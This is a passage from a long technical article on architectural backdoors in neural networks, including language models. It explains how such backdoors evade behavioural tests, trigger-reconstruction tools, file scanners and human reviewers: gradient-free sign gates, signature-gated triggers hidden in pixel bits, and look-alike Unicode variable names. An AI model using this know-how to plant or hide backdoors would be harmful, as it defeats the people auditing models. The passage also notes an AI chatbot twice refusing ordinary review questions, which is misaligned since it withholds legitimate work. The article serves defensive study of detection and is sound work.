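- Neural Cleanse looks for a class that an unusually small change can make the network choose. It gave the attacker's class scores between 0.62 and 0.90, well below its alarm level of 2.
- STRIP mixes each incoming image with clean ones and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously stable. It did no better than guessing.
- Fine-pruning, which removes inactive filters and then fine-tunes, lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 72.6%.

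The first two defences assume that one trigger works on many images, but EVAS makes a new trigger for each image. Pang and colleagues write that fine-pruning affected EVAS even less than ResNet18, but their figures support this only on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, both networks lost about nine points, and on ImageNet16, EVAS lost 23 points while ResNet18 lost 15.

### Is it a backdoor or an adversarial example?

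Researchers have long known that a small, calculated change to a picture can fool an ordinary image classifier. The changed picture is called an adversarial example, and it works without a backdoor. A change calculated for one network often fools another that learned the same task. A trained trigger generator does much the same thing as these calculations, which would explain why it works on both ResNet18 and random cells.

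After retraining, the attack's average success rate on the three ordinary networks was 39% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100, compared with 65% and 49% for EVAS. Measured roughly this way, the chosen structure added about 26 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100. Most of the attack's success came from the fitted trigger, which an attacker could have used without influencing the architecture.

Pang and colleagues hypothesise that the EVAS cell does better because certain combinations of convolutions create "shortcuts" for recognising triggers. In the preprint, they tried all 32 ways of choosing between 1 by 1 and 3 by 3 convolutions on five of the cell's connections. Success ranged from 48% to 87%, with a median of 58%, about the same as ResNet18. Only two of the 32 cells exceeded 70%, and changing a single convolution in the best one cut its success from 87% to 48%.

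If the effect is real, it is therefore limited to a few very particular cells. It may also be partly noise. The best of the 32 has exactly the same clean accuracy as the cell in the main tests, so the two are probably identical, yet its success rate is given as 87% in one place and 81.5% in the other. Random cell 2 also behaved oddly, since fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 weakened the attack more than retraining from scratch did. The main tests used only one EVAS cell, and no range of results from repeated runs was given. Repeating them with many EVAS and ordinary cells would show how much the search contributes.

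Pang and colleagues call an architecture exploitable if some generator can bring the attacker's error below a chosen threshold. With a loose enough threshold, ResNet18 is exploitable too, so this definition doesn't settle whether the EVAS cell is backdoored. "Backdoor-prone" describes the cell better than "backdoored" because it has no trigger detector and no payload.

### How an attacker could influence the search

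Publishing an architecture is the simplest route and the one assumed in EVAS. The attacker runs the search privately and can check the result before publishing it.

An attacker could use a tampered search tool to target developers who insist on running the search themselves. The tool could add κ to its usual score, or ignore the search and always return a cell that the attacker had prepared. Pang and colleagues didn't test this attack. An attacker with that much control would probably do better to add a hand-built detector to the winning network, where it would be hard to notice because architectures from automated searches are already irregular and hard to read.

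Poisoning the data that the search uses requires the least access, because developers often collect images from the internet. Coalson, Wang and colleagues tested this against DARTS on CIFAR-10 in *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (2024), but they wanted the search to return inaccurate networks, not backdoor-prone ones.

They first reversed the DARTS objective to see what the worst architecture would look like. The worst cell had no convolutions and consisted almost entirely of pooling. They then altered training images, too slightly for a person to notice, to try to push DARTS away from convolutions. Their attacker knew how the search worked and could alter up to 10% of the images. After each search, they trained the resulting network on clean data, so any loss of accuracy would come from its structure.

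| Search | Accuracy of the resulting network |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DARTS | 97.2% |
| Architectures chosen at random | 96.9% |
| Reversed objective | 93.5% |
| 1% to 10% of images with the crafted changes | 97.0% to 97.3% |
| 1% to 10% of images with random noise | 97.1% to 97.2% |
| 1% of images with random wrong labels | 97.1% |
| 5% of images with random wrong labels | 96.2% |
| 10% of images with random wrong labels | 96.4% |

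The crafted changes did no more harm than random noise. Wrong labels did more harm, and at 5% and 10% they made the search worse than choosing an architecture at random. But random choice was only 0.3 points behind DARTS, so an attacker who just wants to waste the search has little to gain.

Coalson and colleagues say the failure occurred mainly because the crafted changes were fitted too closely to the networks used to design them, and because they worked against the search's objective of high accuracy, which all the clean images supported. The second reason might apply less to an attacker who wants a backdoor-prone cell, because the EVAS cell was also accurate. However, nobody has shown that poisoned data can steer a search towards such a cell, and the experiment covers only one search method.

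### VillainNet: a backdoor in one subnetwork

Some developers train a supernet, a large network that contains many smaller ones with shared weights. They let the device choose a subnetwork as conditions change instead of picking a single one themselves. A self-driving car might use a large, accurate subnetwork when it drives slowly in a storm and a smaller, faster one in sunshine. A supernet can contain up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks.

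In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) hid a backdoor in a chosen subnetwork or a small group of similar ones. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a car misread marked road signs only in storms.

The shared weights make such a backdoor hard to confine to the target subnetwork. When the researchers poisoned the whole supernet in the usual way, with a black square as the trigger, the attack worked on almost every subnetwork. When they trained only the target on poisoned images, the backdoor still worked more than half the time on every subnetwork above a modest size.

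VillainNet combines two goals at each training step. The target subnetwork learns to give the attacker's answer to triggered images, while other subnetworks, drawn at random, learn to give the correct answer. The second goal counts for more if the other subnetwork is very different from the target. One measure of this difference is the amount of computation, and another is the depth and width of the layers. In the researchers' example, two subnetworks need almost the same amount of computation, but their layers differ by 40% of the largest possible difference. Weighting the second goal by computation would let the backdoor spread from one to the other, while weighting it by depth and width would help prevent this.

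The attack succeeded on about 99% of triggered images, as often as ordinary poisoning. A defender testing subnetworks at random would need to try 66 on average to find the backdoor, and up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted version. These figures are for a defender who doesn't know which subnetworks to test first. The device's software contains the rules for choosing a subnetwork, and the attacker has to know them to pick a useful target. A defender who read the same rules could start with the subnetworks that the device uses, so three tests would be enough for a device that uses only three.

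VillainNet is a weight-level backdoor. The attacker adds nothing to the graph, and retraining the supernet from scratch with clean data and clean code would remove the backdoor. The architecture matters only because the choice of subnetwork is a second condition for activating the backdoor, alongside the trigger in the image. However, training a supernet often takes more than a thousand hours of GPU time, according to Oygenblik and colleagues, so developers share trained supernets, which gives an attacker a way to distribute a poisoned one.

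## Why do tests of a model's behaviour miss these backdoors?

Tests of a model's behaviour miss architectural backdoors mainly because they are very unlikely to include a trigger that only the attacker knows, and because most tools that search for triggers look for traces of training, which a hand-built trigger detector doesn't leave.

### Accuracy tests and random inputs

An accuracy test can catch a tampered model only if it makes more mistakes than a clean one. If the backdoor's trigger detector returns exactly 0 on clean inputs, the backdoored model gets the same score as the clean one on any test set without the trigger, however large.

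A tester could instead try to hit the trigger with random inputs. Suppose the trigger fixes n bits of the input, and each bit of a random input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One test hits the trigger with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and N tests hit it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᴺ.

| Bits in the trigger | Chance per test | Result of a billion tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | About 62.5 million hits |
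| 64 | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | A 1 in 18 billion chance of even one hit |

Fifty tests would find the 4-bit trigger with 96% probability. For the 64-bit trigger, running 2⁶⁴ tests would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second.

The tester also has to recognise when an input has triggered the backdoor. Most small images of random black-and-white noise would set off a 3 by 3 checkerboard detector. But noise has no correct label, so the tester would see only that the network gives many noise images the same answer, which a clean network may do too. If the tester had a clean copy of the model, comparing the two would reveal the difference.

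Comparing altered versions of a model doesn't reveal a backdoor that they all contain. Metamorphic testing changes a model in ways that shouldn't affect its answers, compiles each version and looks for disagreements. Clifford and colleagues expect this to find ordinary compiler bugs but not the ImpNet backdoor, which behaves the same way in every version.

### Trigger reconstruction

Neural Cleanse searches for a class that an unusually small change to an image can produce. For each class, it starts with an arbitrary pattern and adjusts the pattern until the network assigns images marked with it to that class. At each step, it uses the gradient to choose which pixels to change and in which direction.

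The method assumes that a pattern close to the trigger already changes the scores a little. The exponential checkerboard detector partly meets this condition. In the factor that responds to white, (eˣ − 1)¹⁰, the slope is about 0.3 for a light grey pixel of value 0.5 and about 3,500 for a white pixel. Once the search has some fairly light and dark pixels side by side, the gradient can lead it towards the trigger, so the method may find a smooth detector like this one.

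A gate built from the sign function gives the search no slope to follow. Suppose it returns 1 for pixels above 0.9 and −1 for pixels below. Raising a pixel from 0.3 to 0.4 does not change the output, so the slope is 0, as it is everywhere except at the jump. An equality operator has the same problem. The search can therefore use only the slopes from the ordinary part of the network, and it returns patterns that would also influence a clean model. A defender could replace the sign function with a smooth approximation, but only after finding the function in the graph.

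### Clustering and pruning

For each class, activation clustering records the internal values that the training examples produce and checks whether they form two groups. In the BadNets experiment, marked stop signs and real speed-limit signs had the same label but looked different, so their internal values would probably differ. An architectural backdoor needs no poisoned examples, so the training data can be clean, with no second group to find.

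Clustering live inputs might work against some designs, such as the checkerboard attack, which puts very large numbers into the middle of the network. Those numbers would stand out. An override at the output would be harder to detect this way because it leaves the earlier values almost unchanged.

Fine-pruning removes inactive filters because a learned backdoor often uses a network's spare capacity. A detector made of comparisons has no filters to remove. DeepPayload's trained detector has filters, so pruning could damage it if the tool reached that part of the graph. Childress and colleagues write that fine-grained pruning can disable simple single-path backdoors. If the detector has no learned weights, the pruning tool would have to delete operators as well as weights.

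These conclusions follow from how the tools work, and few measured scores exist for backdoors with hand-built trigger detectors. EVAS and DcL-BD got past several detection tools, but both depend on learned weights, so their scores don't show how those tools would perform against a logic circuit.

### A scanner for poisoned language models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for backdoors in a language model's weights. The scanner first prompts the model with special tokens from its chat template, which can make the model repeat text memorised in training. It then picks out suspicious strings from this text and ranks them as possible triggers. The table compares the signs the scanner relies on with what an exact-match detector in the graph would produce.

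| Sign | Poisoned weights | Exact-match detector in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | The model repeats parts of the poisoned data, often including the trigger | There is no poisoned data to repeat |
| Attention | The model focuses on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt | The detector doesn't need the attention mechanism |
| Predictability | The trigger makes the output far less random | The same may happen if the payload forces a fixed answer |
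| Tolerance | Part of the trigger often works too | Only the exact trigger works |

The memorised text matters most because the scanner takes its candidate triggers from it. If the model never trained on the trigger, the scanner would include it only by chance, which could happen with a common word such as "image" but is very unlikely with a rare string.

Other research supports the last row for learned backdoors. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers in poisoned models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A defender therefore has many chances to find a learned backdoor by accident, whereas a detector that compares token numbers responds to only one sequence.

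The assumption about memorised text doesn't always hold, even for learned backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This is a hard case for the scanner because the trigger is a style of writing, not a fixed string.

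Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, before and after planting backdoors in them, and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms. It says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The work covers only backdoors that a model learns in training. Microsoft treats tampering with a model's code as a separate threat and recommends malware scanners for it. Both kinds of scanner could miss an architectural backdoor made of standard operators, since it needs neither poisoned weights nor code that attacks the host computer.

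### A trigger that nobody else can produce

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives the strongest result on hiding backdoors from tests. It replaces the fixed trigger pattern with a digital signature. Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler version that uses a checksum. They divide the input's numbers into n groups and choose a secret bit for each group. The backdoor activates if the count of non-negative numbers is odd in every group whose secret bit is 1 and even in every group whose secret bit is 0.

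For example, suppose two groups have the secret bits 1 and 0, and their inputs are (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and (−0.3, 0.5, −0.2). The first group has two non-negative numbers but needs an odd number of them, so the attacker changes −0.1 to 0.1. The second has one but needs an even number, so the attacker changes −0.2 to 0.2. If the secret bits are chosen at random, the chance that they match any given input is 2⁻ⁿ for n groups, or 1 in 4 here. With 64 groups, the chance is the same as for the 64-bit trigger above, but the attacker can turn any input into a trigger by changing at most 64 signs.

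Anyone who reads the network can also read the secret bits and use the backdoor. A digital signature prevents this. It uses two keys: a secret signing key, which produces signatures, and a verification key, which can only check them. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker builds the verification key and a signature check into the network and keeps the signing key.
2. The network treats each input as three parts: ordinary content w, a bit y that stands for the answer the attacker wants, and a possible signature σ.
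3. If σ is a valid signature of w and y, the network gives the answer that y specifies. Otherwise it gives its normal answer.

In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could then sell customers a service that guarantees approval by changing a few minor details of their applications, such as the last digits of the amount.

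An image has plenty of room for a signature. An Ed25519 signature, a common type, is 512 bits long. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image contains 3,072 colour values, so the attacker could store the signature in the lowest bit of one value in six, where nobody would see it.

### What "undetectable" means

The guarantee concerns a tester who can only query the model. Suppose the tester receives either the honest model or the backdoored one, without knowing which, and can send any inputs, choosing each after seeing the earlier answers. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the two models apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length.

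The backdoored model and the original can differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference would have forged a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient procedure can do this. This guarantee is stronger than the low odds of finding a trigger by random testing, because it also covers clever searches, including attempts to reconstruct the trigger.

A second guarantee, non-replicability, means that seeing the backdoor in use doesn't enable someone to make new inputs that trigger it. Someone who sees many signed loan applications still can't sign a new one, whereas anyone who sees a sticker on a road sign can copy it.

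Neither guarantee hides the signature check from someone who reads the graph. The check and its verification key are in the network, and a loan classifier has no obvious need for them. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that a reader may be able to tell that the model has a backdoor. That reader could reject the model or remove the check, but couldn't produce an input that activates the backdoor, and so couldn't demonstrate the fault. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build certain signature checks as shallow networks that look more like trained ones, though they don't prove that this would fool anyone.

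### Attempts to build one

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They hide a message and its signature in the lowest bits of chosen pixels. A verifier runs beside the classifier and, if the signature is valid, swaps the highest score with that of another class. They also propose legitimate uses, such as proving who owns a stolen model.

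*Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Bros, 2024) describes a browser simulation published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It uses small networks that sort points on a plane into blue and orange. The backdoor computes a checksum from the digits of a number and reverses a sign if the checksum equals a secret value. In one example, moving a point by less than 0.00000002 changed the network's answer from blue to orange, with near-total confidence both times.

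The trigger needs enough bits that ordinary inputs rarely activate it by chance. In one version of the simulation, the checksum has only 256 possible values, and with the secret value 113 the backdoor changed the labels of 13 ordinary test points, which an accuracy test could reveal. In another, the checksum has 10 possible values but must match at four nodes at once, which should take 10,000 random attempts on average. Bajcsy and Bros measured about 9,600 and 9,700.

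Training a network with the checksum in place was unstable, and the weights didn't learn the checksum. Loading those weights into a clean network didn't transfer the backdoor.

However, this checksum isn't cryptographically secure, because anyone who reads the code can work out a matching input. The simulation therefore doesn't test the guarantees of the signature version. Bajcsy and Bros also point out that lower-precision hardware would leave fewer digits in which to hide the change.

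### Hiding from someone who reads the whole model

A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient procedure can recognise it, even given a complete description of the model, including its architecture and weights. Researchers have proved this property only for particular kinds of model.

| Result | Kind of model | Hidden from a reader of the model? | Where the backdoor is |
|---|---|---|---|
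| Signature check (2022) | Any | No | Structure |
| Random features (2022) | One hidden layer with random weights | Yes | Weights |
| Obfuscated networks (2024) | Any, if the honest version is also obfuscated | Yes | Whole converted network |
| Random first layer (2026) | Deep networks under certain conditions | Yes | Weights |

The second row is a separate result from the same 2022 paper. It concerns Random Fourier Features, a training method that fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the last layer. Each feature is

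cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

where g is a list of random numbers, b is a random shift, and ⟨g, x⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of g and the input x and adding the results. The attacker picks a secret vector ω and draws each g so that ⟨g, ω⟩ is very close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or 2.5. Adding ω to the input then moves each cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. When every feature changes sign, so does their weighted sum, and the network gives the opposite answer.

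Telling these numbers from honestly drawn random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. But the attacker adds no operators, so this is a weight-level backdoor, and honestly drawing new random numbers would remove it. It is also easy to copy, because anyone who has the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get ω.

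In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) instead assume that companies scramble every model before release to protect trade secrets, using a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. Anyone inspecting a model then expects it to be unreadable, and a backdoored one looks no different. The researchers extend the idea to language models by hiding the trigger in the choice of words, but describe their constructions as purely theoretical. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical.

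Their own method needs no obfuscation. It applies to deep networks whose first layer compresses the input with fixed random weights and whose later layers roughly preserve distances. The attacker chooses the first layer's weights together with a secret vector that the layer maps almost to zero. Adding this vector to an input changes the input a lot but the output very little, which could make two different items look like a match. If the first layer compresses strongly enough, even a reader with unlimited computing power has little chance of telling these weights from ones chosen without a backdoor.

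## Why does inspecting model files and graphs rarely find them?

Inspecting model files rarely finds architectural backdoors because most scanners search for dangerous code, while these backdoors consist of ordinary arithmetic that benign models also use. Reviewers often have no trusted copy of the graph to compare with, either. The backdoor's logic is still visible in the graph's operators, so someone who looks closely at the right part of a small graph has a fair chance of recognising it.

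### Scanners look for dangerous code

Most model scanners are meant to stop files that attack the user's computer. The main worry is pickle, a Python format that PyTorch has long used for saved models. A pickle file can name functions for Python to run while loading it, so a scanner checks those functions for dangerous ones. According to JFrog, a software security company with its own scanner, Hugging Face and Microsoft built the open-source scanner Picklescan to check saved models for threats.

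polyconnect's *poca-SoccerTwos*, a football-playing model on Hugging Face, shows what such a check covers. Its pickle file names four functions, all of which only rebuild stored tables of numbers, and Hugging Face marks the file "Safe". The label means that loading the file is unlikely to run malicious code. It doesn't cover what the network computes.

ModelScan, a tool from the AI security company Protect AI, also looks for Keras lambda layers, which can hold arbitrary Python functions, and for custom TensorFlow operators. In an early survey of more than 400,000 models, the company found 3,354 that used functions capable of running arbitrary code. Hugging Face's scans had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe.

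Scanners can therefore give different results even for code, which is easier to check because a tool can use a list of dangerous functions. No such list can work for arithmetic, because a scanner that rejected multiplication, addition and comparison would reject almost every neural network.

### Each operator is ordinary on its own

A scanner could look for suspicious combinations of operators instead, but there are too many ways to build the same logic. Langford and colleagues ran a random search for NAND gates made from common operators. With four operations, they found 1,067 exact versions and another 7,709 that were almost exact. One of their shorter examples is

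cos(tan(min(a, sinh(b)))),

which gives 1 if either input is 0 and about 0.013 if both are 1. It has nothing visibly in common with the gate made from the sign function, and few readers would guess that it is a logic gate at all.

The constants in a trigger detector don't stand out much either. The red-pixel detector that Schulz and colleagues added to ResNet compares the three colour channels with three fixed numbers. The standard code for GoogLeNet rescales those channels with fixed numbers such as 0.229 and 0.485, so the detector looks like routine image preparation until the reader works out what it does.

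The extra logic can also be a tiny part of a modern graph. For example, Get and Set add 19 operators to a language model.

### Honest graphs contain similar structures

Many networks without backdoors have an extra path around part of the network, which is the most obvious sign of a backdoor. ResNet's skip connections, for example, carry data around groups of layers. Langford and colleagues print the graph of YOLOv5, a harmless object detector, and remark that its lower part "looks a lot like a backdoor". YOLO models commonly have separate outputs for small, medium and large objects. In the version that Schulz and colleagues examined, the graph also joins two results just before each output. A reviewer would expect a backdoor's payload to have similar branches and joins near the output.

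Long chains of operators without learned weights are another possible sign. Some honest activation functions contain them too. One is Mish, which computes

x · tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)).

The Mish activation function uses an exponential, an addition, a logarithm, a hyperbolic tangent and a multiplication. The checkerboard detector uses a similar mix of exponentials, subtractions, powers and multiplications. The two differ in how their outputs affect the rest of the network, which a reviewer can learn only by tracing those outputs.

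Unexplained numbers are also common. A popular definition of MobileNetV3, a compact image classifier, contains a table of 15 rows of six numbers, including 2.3 and 2.5. Langford and colleagues expect this problem to grow as developers use automated search to fit models to particular chips. An attacker can also use existing obfuscation tools to make any network look like the product of such a search.

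### Graph viewers and lists of layers leave things out

Some ways of viewing a model's structure omit the backdoor. PyTorch, for example, can print a list of the layers that a model declares. Langford and colleagues printed this list for their small classifier with logic gates, and it did not include the gates. Similarly, a list for the cat-and-dog network from the first section would show two layers, whether or not some arithmetic between them adds s to h.

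According to Langford and colleagues, Torchviz, a tool that draws PyTorch models, shows only components that have parameters, so most architectural backdoors don't appear in its diagrams. Briglia and colleagues rely on a similar gap by storing their steering vector as a buffer, which keeps it out of the list of trainable parameters. The vector is still in the saved file, so a developer who listed every stored array would find it, but would learn little from a row of numbers with a harmless name.

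Netron, a free viewer for model files, draws the graph, which gives a much better view. Schulz and colleagues published pictures of their edited ResNet with the backdoor in red and the original network in green, and the new branches from the input are easy to see. A real victim would see the graph without those colours, which may be enough to spot the backdoor in ResNet, because many developers know its normal shape, but is much less help with a graph of several thousand operators.

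The graph also changes before deployment. An exporter may combine a matrix multiplication and the addition after it into one operator, which would reduce the cat-and-dog network from five operators to three, and a compiler fuses operators further. Langford and colleagues advise developers to check the graph after all these optimisations, but admit that the backdoor is then harder to find.

### Often there is no trusted graph to compare with

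A reviewer with a clean reference graph can check whether each operator should be there, without having to judge whether it looks suspicious. But many models have no such reference. A company may publish its model only as a finished file, and a network found by automated search has no earlier published design.

Some models differ from the official version on purpose. Briglia and colleagues describe an attacker who offers a faster "fork", or modified copy, of a well-known model. Developers expect its code to differ from the original's because the changes are supposed to make the model faster.

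The usual warning signs are also too common to be useful. Hugging Face's transformers library runs a provider's own model code only if the developer sets an option called trust_remote_code. Briglia and colleagues point out that models from Microsoft and Salesforce also need this option, so a developer who sees it has little reason to suspect an attack.

Comparing graphs is hard even with a good reference. If the official graph has five operators and the downloaded one has three, the exporter may have caused the difference. A tool that ignores such differences must verify that the two graphs compute the same thing, or it may also ignore an inserted multiplication and addition.

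### How well do people spot these backdoors?

Langford and colleagues tested whether people could find these backdoors by inspection. The 11 participants, all from a university computer science department, were five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates. The researchers wrote backdoors for six standard image models and tried to make them hard to detect.

In the first part, participants had not been told about backdoors. Each saw five pairs of models, had a minute to read each model's code, and chose the model they preferred from each pair. In the pairs with one backdoored model, participants chose it 12 times out of 36. They said they based their choices on simplicity, coding style and familiarity, and the few who noticed the malicious code dismissed it.

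That one-third figure doesn't measure how well the backdoors were hidden, because the two models in a pair had different architectures. All seven people who compared MobileNetV2 with MNASNet chose the clean MNASNet, but they may have just preferred its architecture. One participant rejected a model because it contained ReLU6, a standard activation function.

In the second part, the researchers explained what an architectural backdoor does and warned that the models might contain one. Participants then had two minutes to search each model. This table covers the 30 reviews of backdoored models.

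| Model | Reviews | Backdoor found |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 |
| Swin Transformer | 6 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 11 |

The published total is 10, but the rows add up to 11, which also matches the published rate of 37%. Participants found the backdoor in eight of 11 reviews of ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2, but in only three of 19 reviews of the other four models. A different selection of models could therefore have produced a much higher or lower overall rate.

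The Swin Transformer backdoor used variable names that look like "x" but are Cyrillic or Coptic letters. Python treats these as separate variables, so the data took a different route from the one the code seemed to show. The code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters and drew the letters slightly differently, yet only one of six reviewers found the backdoor. This trick works only on people reading the source code, because an exported graph records the real connections.

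Participants also raised many false alarms, suspecting something harmless in 10 of 25 reviews of clean models. Langford and colleagues report an overall misidentification rate of 74%, which matches their published totals of 29 wrong suspicions out of 39. The most common false suspicion was standard code that downloads trained weights, followed by GoogLeNet's image rescaling. Suspecting the download code was reasonable, since downloaded weights can contain a backdoor of their own. Even when participants found the real backdoor, they were unsure about it half the time.

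Langford and colleagues call these results anecdotal and say the sample is too small for statistical conclusions. Childress and colleagues nevertheless write in their survey that only 37% of "professional reviewers" noticed the backdoor, but the participants were mostly students, and the 37% is a share of reviews, not of people.

Briglia and colleagues ran a similar study in 2026 with a better comparison. Their 14 participants (one master's student, 10 PhD students and three people from industry) received a clean and a backdoored version of the same file for each of two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The backdoor changed about 1% to 1.5% of each file and matched the style of the surrounding code.

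The participants first had 15 minutes to read all four files and choose the version of each model they preferred. Eight of the 14 chose the backdoored file for Qwen3-VL, and 10 did for BLIP. Nobody raised a security concern, and some liked what they took to be additional features. The added code didn't seem to put people off, but these results don't show that they preferred it. If all 14 had chosen at random, 10 or more would have picked the backdoored file about 9% of the time.

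After a warning and a description of the attack, the participants had five more minutes to find the suspicious lines. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. That is one success in 28 attempts, or about 4%, compared with 37% in the earlier study.

Briglia and colleagues made the task easier than a real review by giving participants the right files, whereas a developer would have to search a whole repository and the packages it depends on. Participants also had a clean version of each altered file, so they could have compared the two line by line and searched only the lines that differed. But they had about five minutes in total for each file. A paid security reviewer might spend days on a model, and neither study tested a review that long.

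### An early trial with language models

On 21 January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the same six backdoored models and two clean ones to GPT-3.5 and Google's chatbot Bard. They asked three questions about each model. The table shows how many of the six backdoors each system identified and, in brackets, how many of its answers would have helped an expert.

| Question | Bard | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
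| Is anything suspicious? | 3 (and 3 helpful) | 0 (and 2 helpful) |
| Can you identify a backdoor? | 3 (and 1 helpful) | 1 |
| Could anything be an architectural backdoor? (with a definition and an example) | 2 (and 2 helpful) | 0 |

Giving Bard the definition and example didn't improve its results, partly because it twice refused to answer. The open question about whether anything looked suspicious also produced many false alarms. GPT-3.5 listed five to ten harmless components for every model, including nine for a clean one.

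Langford and colleagues conclude that language models outperform people at this task. The evidence is thin, since it compares three backdoors out of six with 11 reviews out of 30, and only Bard did well. Both systems are long out of date, so the trial can't show how well current models would do. A newer model that can trace what code computes has an advantage over a reader who judges it by style. Code that checks for one exact pattern and then overrides the output is hard to explain innocently once someone understands it.

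### What the scanners' alarms mean

Some commercial scanners now look for architectural backdoors as well as dangerous code. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, flags suspicious ONNX files with the code PAIT-ONNX-200 and suspicious TensorFlow SavedModel files with PAIT-TF-200. Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats* describes the TensorFlow alert, and Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* describes the ONNX one. Both define an architectural backdoor as typically "a parallel path from model input to model output". Neither explains how the scanner distinguishes a malicious path from a harmless one, and both suggest opening the model in Netron.

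JFrog's similar category, *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs*, lists hidden layers, structures that bypass key computations, and conditional paths.

The term "parallel path" describes DeepPayload and the red-pixel backdoor in ResNet well, but it fits other designs poorly. The version of ShadowLogic that makes a model classify German shepherds as Pomeranians needs no new path from the input, and a shared-path backdoor has no separate route for its signal. A scanner that looked only for parallel paths would miss both.

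Inspection could also flag harmless models, and SoccerTwos.onnx may be an example. Guardian labels this file as containing an architectural backdoor, and Childress and colleagues present it as evidence that such structures already appear in public models. SoccerTwos is a simulated football game, and students in a Hugging Face course train a player for it, as dawnandscience's *ML-Agents SoccerTwos Model for Deep RL Course Unit 7* explains. Many of them upload the result.

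The same warning appears on uploads by different people. In polyconnect's upload, the ONNX file is marked "Suspicious", but the pickle file from the same training run is "Safe". Hugging Face also marks the ONNX files in adotryx's and mathreader's *poca-SoccerTwos* uploads as suspicious, and reports six suspicious files in eolang's *DRL-poca-SoccerTwos*. In October 2024, Guardian issued its architectural backdoor alert for two more game-playing models, Palo Alto Networks' *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* and *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget*.

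The export tool these people share probably produces a structure that the scanner mistakes for a backdoor. They are very unlikely to have all planted backdoors separately in their coursework. Game-playing networks, for instance, often have a second input that lists the moves currently allowed and apply it just before the output, which would look like a parallel path on a graph. A tampered export tool would also explain the pattern, but nobody has published evidence of one, or a trigger that works on any of these files.

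Models from well-known companies can also raise alerts. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* records the same ONNX alert for an NVIDIA model scanned on 27 July 2026. The label is "Suspicious", which alone doesn't establish that anyone can trigger a backdoor in the model.

False alarms are a serious problem for any search for something rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million models contain an architectural backdoor, and that a scanner catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the clean models. Of its 10,099 alarms, 9,999 would be false. A reviewer who checked them by hand would find about one real backdoor per 100 flagged models, and would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before the end. Scanners for dangerous code also raise false alarms. JFrog gives the example of a harmless test model marked "Unsafe".

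The best-known figures about Guardian come from Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), which reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. That total covers every kind of issue, so it doesn't measure architectural backdoors specifically. Childress and colleagues repeat it in their introduction as if Guardian had flagged all 352,000 for structures resembling architectural backdoors.

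Their survey is also inconsistent about how strong the evidence is. In one passage, they write that scans "confirm" that tampered export tools have added hidden logic to honest models. In another, they write that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the flagged structures, and that they treat these structures as suspicious rather than as "confirmed exploits". Only the second description fits the published evidence.

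### There is little to test a scanner on

To test a scanner, researchers need a large collection of models labeled as backdoored or clean. Childress and colleagues note that BackdoorBench, a standard collection for backdoor research, deals mostly with poisoned data and altered weights. A scanner's score on BackdoorBench is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects logic hidden in the graph.

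A useful test set would need both backdoored models and clean models with unusual structures, such as YOLOv5, networks from automated searches and the SoccerTwos exports. Without these clean models, a scanner could score well by flagging every model that has an extra branch. The backdoors would also need to vary in design, including some that read only the model's output and some that a compiler adds.

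Childress and colleagues write that such a benchmark already partly exists. They say that Round 15 of TrojAI, a US government programme run by NIST and the research agency IARPA, switched from triggers in the input to structural trojans in the graph in 2024. Several other second-hand claims in their survey don't match the original sources, so this one needs to be checked against NIST's own description of the round.

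## Which defences work, and what must each assume?

The most dependable defence is to rebuild the model from a trusted definition with trusted tools, because this removes hidden graph logic without anyone having to find it. It assumes that a trusted definition exists and that the exporter and compiler do not insert backdoors themselves. Other defences can work without these assumptions, but they give weaker protection, and researchers have tested only a few of them on architectural backdoors.

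### Comparing or replacing the graph

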